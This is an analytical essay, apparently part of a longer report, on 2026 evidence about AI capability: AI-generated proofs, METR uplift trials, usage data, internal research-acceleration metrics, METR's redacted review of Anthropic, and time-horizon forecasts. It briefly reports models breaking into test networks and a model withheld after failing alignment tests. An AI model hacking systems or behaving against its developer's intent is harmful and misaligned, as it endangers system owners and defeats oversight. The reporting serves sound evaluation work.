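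The mathematics published since then is strong evidence that their doubts about novelty don't apply to AI mathematics in general. Two weeks after the article, OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the text baffling at first, but according to Aaronson she said that it contains a completely new construction. By early November, Aaronson's blog was advertising a two-hour talk in which she would explain the construction.

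More proofs followed in November. One settled a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that an earlier attempt at a proof had turned out to be wrong. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Same-day proofs from two companies are hard to explain as marketing, especially since both come with Lean certificates.

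A Lean certificate guarantees that a proof is correct but not that it is new, so Gebru and Bender were still right to ask about novelty. A reader of Aaronson's post on the Riemann hypothesis pointed to an announcement that a human mathematician might have proved the hypothesis months earlier, in a far shorter paper. The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system is also about whether people had found the system first.

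Their explanation is partly right about security. Anthropic says a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet in the break-ins it disclosed. But poor security only makes a break-in easier, and breaking into a badly secured target is little evidence of how a model would do against a better-secured one. Epoch AI's review is more informative about skill. In December, the UK AI Security Institute also reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened, though undefended, test network.

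Their point that a company is responsible for a badly isolated test does not depend on how capable its model is. Green (2026) goes further in *Deconstructing AI Hype* and argues that hype is harmful because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, not because it misdescribes AI. His argument is compatible with every proof and hacking result in this section.

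## Evidence from real work

Researchers study how much AI helps in everyday work through randomized trials and records of what people use it for. AI companies have also started to count how often agents finish tasks their own staff give them. Benchmarks and case reports don't show how much AI helps day to day, because benchmarks contain tasks that testers prepared and case reports describe successes that somebody chose to publish.

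### Trials with software developers

A randomized trial can measure *uplift*, how much better or faster people work with AI than without it. In the best-known example, which METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on software they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, mostly a code editor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

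The developers in METR's trial had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80 minutes with it, but they had needed 119. The models in that trial are long out of date, but the mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI surveyed 101 people and found that the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Respondents didn't have to make that trade, so their answers may be even less reliable than the METR developers' estimates of work they had just finished.

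METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that its method was becoming unreliable. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Forty-seven new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thought the true time saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. AI saves 25% overall, but if the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving. Some developers also ran several agents at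 once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

METR has also experimented with automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Developers can't hold back their favourite tasks from such an analysis, but it has no control group, so somebody has to guess how long the work would have taken by hand. People also ask agents to do some things they would never have bothered to do themselves.

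### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through a set of practical biology tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

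With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, though chance could explain that difference too. In a statistical model of all the tasks, AI multiplied the success rate by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

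The participants worked in the summer of 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Frontier models have gained about 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index since the experiment, at a rate of 14 points a year. That is roughly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. So the trial is useful evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make most beginners competent at laboratory work, but it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

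A trial like this also tests the person and the model together. A model can give a correct answer that a beginner misunderstands or lacks the manual skill to carry out. Uplift can therefore be low even when the model's ability is high, and testing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

### What people use AI for

Usage records are much quicker to collect. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic samples about a million conversations from its chat app and a similar number of transcripts from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Claude then matches each one to a task in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks people do in each occupation, and Anthropic's researchers analyze the totals.

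In the January 2026 report, which used data from November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of chat conversations and nearly half of business traffic. The share of chat use taken up by the ten most common tasks fell from 24% in November to 19% in February 2026, so people were using Claude for a wider range of tasks.

None of these shares measures ability. People often ask for help with emails because they write a lot of them, while a model that can prove a famous conjecture may do so only once. A task can also be rare in the records because company rules forbid it or because another product does it more cheaply. And since shares add up to 100%, rapid growth in one kind of use lowers the shares of the others, even if the model has improved at everything.

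The amount of use is no better as a measure of capability. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices outside customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the figure was $2,400, though the agents had not become four times as capable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists OpenAI's explanations for the recent rise, including a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave.

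Besides counting conversations, Anthropic's January report used Claude to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the conversation had succeeded. From these estimates, Anthropic calculated a kind of time horizon for real use, the task length at which success fell to 50%. It was about 3.5 hours in the business traffic and about 19 hours in the chat app. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of the period, was about two hours.

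Chat users can break a long job into pieces and correct Claude along the way, and they tend to bring it tasks they expect it to manage. That probably explains much of the gap between 3.5 and 19 hours. Claude also graded conversations with Claude, usually without being able to check what happened afterwards. These horizons from real use were still longer than the benchmark's, whereas the newer figures from OpenAI and Google are far shorter.

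### How AI companies measure their own work

OpenAI has published two posts titled *Research acceleration*, one in September and one in November. For the first, an AI agent reviewed the tasks that researchers had given to coding agents, estimated how long each would take a person, and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly skew the success rate. If 30 out of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 40 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 30% to 70%.

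For the November post, OpenAI updated the method and counted tasks that agents had completed without human intervention. The first two rows of this table show the results EconoTimes reports for two ranges of human time. The other two come from fitting a METR-style curve to those results.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
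| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation treats the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints. In October, the natural logarithm of the odds of success was −0.16 in the shorter band and −0.62 in the longer one, so it fell by 0.46 when the task length doubled. The horizons follow from that:

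50% horizon = 2.8/2^(0.16/0.46) = 2.2 hours

80% horizon = 2.2/2^(1.386/0.46) = 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes

Two bands are very little to fit a curve to, and the 80% figure extends it well below the shortest task in either.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when researchers asked them to watch training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when asked to write the code that runs finished models. If researchers assigned equal numbers of both tasks, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the total, the rate would be 63% with the same agents. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise since March may not reflect a change in ability.

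Requiring agents to work unaided also makes a big difference. In the September post, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate by more than half. This helps to reconcile the low figures with OpenAI's announcement in the same post that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction, and a system that can do some of these tasks may still fail at most of them.

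Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and longer tasks count for more. The 26% is a share of all the work, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that people chose to delegate. If a company delegated 10% of its work to a model and the model succeeded at 90% of that, the company would score 9% on a measure like Anthropic's and 90% on one like OpenAI's. Anthropic's figure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

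Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that parts of AI research were becoming automated but that people remained involved.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam's ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, compare benchmark-based horizons with internal figures like these, both at 80% success. Google's internal figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also gives a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These multiples imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The 12 minutes is fairly close to the 16 in the table, so Naam does not seem to have misread OpenAI's data.

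Naam's ratio for OpenAI is 33 when the internal results are compared with the benchmark horizon of the models that produced them, and 133 when they are compared with that of the best model available anywhere. The first comparison is fairer, and the benchmark horizon it implies, 33 × 12 minutes or 6.6 hours, is plausible. METR reportedly found that models such as GPT-6 Astra have a 50% horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which would put the 80% horizon of these models at about eight hours.

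The gap looks wider at 80% than at 50%. At 50%, forty hours is 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table, which is still a large gap but only about half of Naam's. The gap may be wider at 80% partly because some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as when a researcher changes the plan, the agent lacks permission to open a file, or the experiment can't work. METR removes or repairs tasks like these, but a company's records contain many of them.

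A small number of such failures can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. If 15% of its tasks now fail whatever their length, the 50% horizon drops to eight hours, but the 80% horizon drops to 29 minutes. If more than 20% fail this way, the model has no 80% horizon, even if it completes every other task.

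Short horizons are imprecise for another reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly differ in difficulty whether they take people two minutes or 30, and both internal figures fall in that range. If the same is true of work at OpenAI, a slightly different success rate could move its horizon from 12 minutes to three or 30. Naam's figure of 33 would then become 132 or 13.

METR and OpenAI may also be counting different people's time. METR counts the time of newcomers to a project. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve the same issues in METR's own code. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take. If that means a researcher who already knows the project, a job that METR would rate at 20 hours might count as four hours or less at OpenAI. Adjusting for this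 would shrink the 18-fold gap to less than fourfold if newcomers take five times as long, and would eliminate it if they take 18 times as long. If "a human" means a newcomer, this difference explains none of the gap.

This difference is partly real and partly a result of the methods used. An experienced researcher remembers why the team abandoned an approach last spring and which warnings are safe to ignore. An agent without that knowledge will fail at some jobs that the researcher can do quickly. Writing the context down, or giving agents access to old discussions, might therefore help more than a better model would. METR's tasks can't show how much this context matters because the people and the models both start with full instructions.

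Real work also has to meet standards that automated tests don't cover. METR (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two of the software projects in its developer trial. The maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. When METR's staff reviewed the code by hand, none of it was ready to use as it stood, because of missing tests, poor documentation or untidy code.

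METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger study in which four maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. The estimate adjusts for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually adopted. The agents had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human developer normally would.

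A benchmark score of 80% could then mean about 40% by a maintainer's standard. On a typical METR curve, success falls from 80% to 40% when tasks become seven or eight times as long. Quality alone could explain a good part of Naam's gap if the halving METR found still holds for newer models and if OpenAI's classifier is as demanding as a maintainer. Neither condition is certain. The newest model in the study is about a year old, and developers now have a target for this kind of quality in FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades code partly on whether maintainers would accept it.

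So Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a task someone can hand to an agent and expect to get back finished. The ratio of 33 is much less reliable, because it depends on the success rate, the kind of work and whose time is used to measure the task. Dividing a METR horizon by 33 would therefore not reliably show what the same model can do at work.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. The figures in the table partly support this. Between March and October, the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. It would have grown 3.8-fold if it had doubled every 3.6 months, the pace reported for METR's new tasks.

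The implied 80% horizon is a poor guide to progress here. It rose only from 13 to 16 minutes because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve and moved its 80% point towards shorter tasks. If agents had completed 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would have given an 80% horizon of 28 minutes. Counting successes directly on tasks of five, ten and 20 minutes would avoid this problem.

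## Inside access and expert judgement

Outsiders can only test models they can run, and AI companies often use stronger ones internally. To estimate what these internal models can do, outsiders depend on results the companies publish, evaluators with access to company data, and the best guesses of well-informed people.

### Models missing from the public rankings

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. For the roughly two months in between, rankings of public models left out a stronger model that was publicly known to exist. Fable 5 only partly closed this gap, because its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

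Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed at the size of the gap just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At 80% success, he put the time horizon of the best public models at a bit over an hour and that of the best internal ones at a bit under two. If those figures mean 1.1 and 1.8 hours, and the horizon doubles every 131 days as METR had measured, public models were behind by

131 × log₂(1.8/1.1) = 93 days

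Three months is a rough figure because METR's doubling time is based on a 50% success rate, but it is close to the two months Anthropic took to release Fable 5.

Sometimes a published result is the only sign of what an internal model can do. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions in computer science with a proof that came from an internal Anthropic model. One assumption was that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow essentially with the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Anyone can check the proof, so outsiders know that a model with this ability existed by early October.

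Some models are never released. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Companies can withhold a model because of its behaviour, so the best public model may be weaker than the best existing one.

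### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a person-year in total. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

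*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But they did not try the unreleased models themselves, and had not asked to, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). If Anthropic had made a mistake in testing those models, METR could easily have missed it.

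Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR added that it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR could date a model that Anthropic never released by the day when most employees got access to it. These internal models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace. Mowshowitz also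 reports that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7.

The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Such variation is expected because the scale has no natural unit, and stretching its upper end makes recent progress look faster. The index alone therefore cannot rule out that Anthropic has hardly sped up.

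Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. For example, if Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the ratio is 1.9. But if its early models were better than their scores suggested, the old pace might have been 13.6 points, and the ratio would be only 1.4. METR also offers the opposite explanation, that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

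METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, which means that if the pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. But METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. Brinsa mentions one researcher who thought hiring was probably the most important. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them.

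METR lists several reasons its estimate could be too high: Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, its benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and the pace could be slower on messy tasks that are hard to grade. But METR may also have underestimated how close Anthropic is to automating more of its research. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that researchers described "signs of life".

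### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

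The redactions weaken some of METR's conclusions more than others. Readers can see the benchmark estimates and how much they vary, but Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for the 80% share are missing. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot tell which bottlenecks it considered or how it ruled them out.

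Trusting METR does not fully solve this problem. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so another competent team might have read the same data differently. There are also reasons for some caution about METR's independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

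The public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out how close the company's estimate of the speed-up from AI was to a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company told the public that the speed-up was large but had not reached two, which a reader could have taken to mean, say, 1.3. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

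In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Greenblatt's picture of April 2026

In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt guessed that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster at the start of April, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. This estimate covers planning software and meeting other engineers as well as writing code. He guessed that AI progress overall was only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster.

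The second number is smaller because engineering is only part of the work that goes into better algorithms. Researchers also have to choose what to try, and they need computing power for their experiments. Better algorithms in turn account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, by Greenblatt's estimate, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. If the share is 60% and nothing else changes, then

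overall pace = 0.6 × pace of algorithmic progress + 0.4

Algorithmic progress that is 1.3 times as fast would make the overall pace 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 = 1.18, inside Greenblatt's range.

Greenblatt also guessed that Anthropic's best internal model would beat a typical company engineer half the time on Anthropic engineering tasks about five hours long, with tasks weighted by their value and engineers who know the code. OpenAI's internal records for March imply a 50% horizon of only 51 minutes. The two figures are for different companies and use different standards. Engineers sometimes fail too, so a model can beat them half the time while succeeding on fewer than half of the tasks.

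He states most of these guesses without giving arguments or saying how confident he is, which makes them hard to challenge individually. Still, some were specific enough to check. For example, he wrote that Anthropic was developing a significantly more capable model called Mythos, and Epoch AI later found a real jump in that model's ability to exploit software flaws.

Greenblatt's estimate of overall progress fits less well with METR's later findings. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average since October 2025 and includes all causes, while his 1.15 to 1.2 covers only the effect of AI. If Anthropic was already moving at 1.9 times its old pace in April and AI contributed a factor of 1.2, other causes must have contributed a factor of about 1.6. That is possible, given METR's view of late 2025. The pace may also have picked up mainly after April, or Greenblatt's figure may have been too low. Mowshowitz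 reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one either.

### What a "speed-up" can mean

People use the same word for very different quantities. Anthropic's staff voted in informal Slack polls on how much the best internal model helped them. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on the automation of its research, counts the code the company's engineers produce. METR (2026) surveyed people on how AI changes the value of their work.

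| Speed-up | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | How much faster people think they do their own work |
| 8 times | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| 3 to 20 times | Greenblatt, April 2026 | How much longer people's current work would take without AI |
| 2 times | METR's survey, March 2026 | How much more valuable people think AI makes their work |
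| 1.6 times | Greenblatt, April 2026 | How much faster engineers would have to work to be as productive without AI |
| 1.15 to 1.2 times | Greenblatt, April 2026 | AI's effect on the pace of overall AI progress |
| 1.9 times | METR, October 2026 | Growth in Anthropic's index scores compared with the earlier rate, from all causes |

Greenblatt's two figures for individual work differ because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose an engineer used to make two charts a week and now has an AI make 40. Making 40 by hand might take 20 times as long as making two, but the engineer would never have made most of them, and the extra 38 may be worth little. Similarly, Anthropic calls its own eightfold figure for code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

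Cotra starts from METR's estimate and works backwards to the speed-up in researchers' labour. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. With the 60% share used above, a doubled overall pace requires algorithmic progress to be 1 + 1/0.6 = 2.7 times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, in the sense that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

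√(labour × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, labour has to increase by a factor of 2.7 squared, or about seven. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so they need more and more labour to keep up the new pace.

The calculated labour speed-up of ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, which Cotra finds surprising. But the agreement is weak evidence. If the overall pace were 1.3 times the old rate, the same calculation would give a speed-up of only about 2.3, before any adjustment for harder ideas. If the pace were three times the old rate, it would give about 19. METR considered both rates plausible. It also treated the Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

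The choice of baseline also matters. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when progress reaches twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. But METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace than that average before AI helped much, twice METR's baseline would be less than twice Anthropic's.

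### Asking the staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the tests the company had used to rule out dangerous research abilities were no longer hard enough to do so. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely, and they said it could not.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If 16 randomly chosen researchers all say no, up to 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, at 95% confidence. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would not help if the researchers shared a mistaken view of the model.

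The coarse questions are probably a more serious weakness. A researcher who thinks Claude can do 10% of a junior colleague's job and one who thinks it can do 90% would both answer no. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated anyone's whole job. Its autumn assessment supports that objection, since it found that the pace of research had doubled while AI still could not do the most important work alone. A survey about full automation could have missed that speedup.

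The researchers also had a stake in the answer. A yes could have meant new safeguards or a delayed release for their employer, which may have discouraged them from giving it, while pride in the model might have inclined them to say yes. Outsiders cannot tell which effect was stronger.

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of this kind, but for other reasons. Its own tests indicated that the model was not capable enough, and nobody had publicly reported since the release that the model had automated a key field of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic also relied on internal research tests and on monitoring for signs of acceleration, much of which was not public.

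People can also overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Respondents to a later METR survey estimated that using AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group it studied, possibly because they knew about the developers' mistake. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high. If respondents exaggerated equally in both years, the rise would still be real, but both figures would be too high.

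### Making judgements checkable

METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, change the framing and offer finer answer options. Publishing the exact questions and every answer, including the missing ones, would let outsiders catch errors like the miscounted response.

Questions about particular projects would be easier to check than questions about a whole job. Before a project starts, researchers could write down the chance that the model will finish it without help by a set date. If they give 80% for each of 50 projects and the model finishes 25, they are overconfident. A company could also choose a few tasks at random for people to do without AI, and compare how long these take with how long the others take. If staff report a 3x speed-up on tasks where the measured speed-up is 1.5x, outsiders would know how far to discount the company's other surveys.

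A company or evaluator could write down its estimate of an unreleased model's abilities and publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would change if anyone edited them. It could publish the document when the model came out, so that outsiders could compare the estimate with their own tests. The wait would have been about two months for Mythos Preview, if Fable 5 is similar enough to stand in for it.

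Redacted evidence needs a different solution, because a later release won't reveal why a company's research sped up. Anthropic could show the same data to a second team and have that team reach its own conclusions before seeing METR's. It could also publish the redacted passages after a fixed delay. Rivals often catch up within months, so much of this information may lose its commercial value in a year or two.

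## What present ability says about the near future

The simplest way to forecast AI capabilities is to measure what models can do now and assume they will keep improving at the recent pace. For METR's time horizons, the calculation is

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

Both inputs are uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Published doubling times range from about seven months, the original long-run trend, to the 3.6 months reported in November. Six months after February, the formula gives these horizons:

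| Horizon in February | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 10 hours | 17 hours |
| 12 hours | 22 hours | 38 hours |
| 66 hours | 120 hours | 210 hours |

Switching to the faster doubling time multiplies the forecast by 1.75, while going from the bottom of the starting interval to the top multiplies it by about 12. The factor of 12 stays the same however far ahead the forecast reaches, but the factor of 1.75 keeps growing. The two are equal after m months, when

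2^(m/3.6 − m/7) = 66/5.3

This gives m = 27, so for forecasts less than about two years ahead, a better measurement of today's models improves accuracy more than a better estimate of the trend.

The 27-month figure is rough because it comes from comparing a 95% interval with two doubling times that happen to have been published. METR's alternative calculations for Opus 4.6 gave horizons between 5 hours 20 minutes and 12 hours. If the true uncertainty were only that wide, the choice of doubling time would matter more than that uncertainty after about nine months.

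The effect of a measurement error also depends on what is being forecast. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, its next published horizon will contain the same error, so someone predicting that number can ignore it, but it matters to someone who wants to know when a model will finish a particular 40-hour job. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was eight hours instead of 12, the job would become feasible two months later than expected with the faster doubling time, and four months later with the slower one.

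### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after its predecessor, made that forecast look too low. Starting from 12 hours with ten months left in the year, a seven-month doubling time gives 32 hours by the end of 2026, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives 82.

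In March Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours. Reaching 100 hours from 12 would require a doubling time of 3.3 months or less, unless the true starting point was higher. Besides the trend, she also considered that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

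If models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person a working week, as reported, the January forecast was too low. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September and the longest horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 80 hours at the end of December. METR's measurements at that length are probably too noisy to distinguish 80 hours from 100.

Cotra also doubts that the formula will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. A month-long software project can be divided fairly well among several people, unlike an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others and make continued progress on a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But even partial success would let teams of agents finish projects far longer than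 one agent's horizon.

The starting point also depends on the kind of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check seem to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while the author had expected a factor of four. At a 3.6-month doubling time, that fivefold underestimate equals more than eight months of progress.

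### A survey of forecasts for 2025

AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Many of them worked in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column below covers the roughly one-third of respondents who also gave an 80% interval. If their intervals had been the right width, about 80% would have contained the outcome.

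| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
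| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall but too low for Cybench and OSWorld. The OSWorld intervals may look better than they were, because the count appears to be based on an outcome of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later raised to 72.6%.

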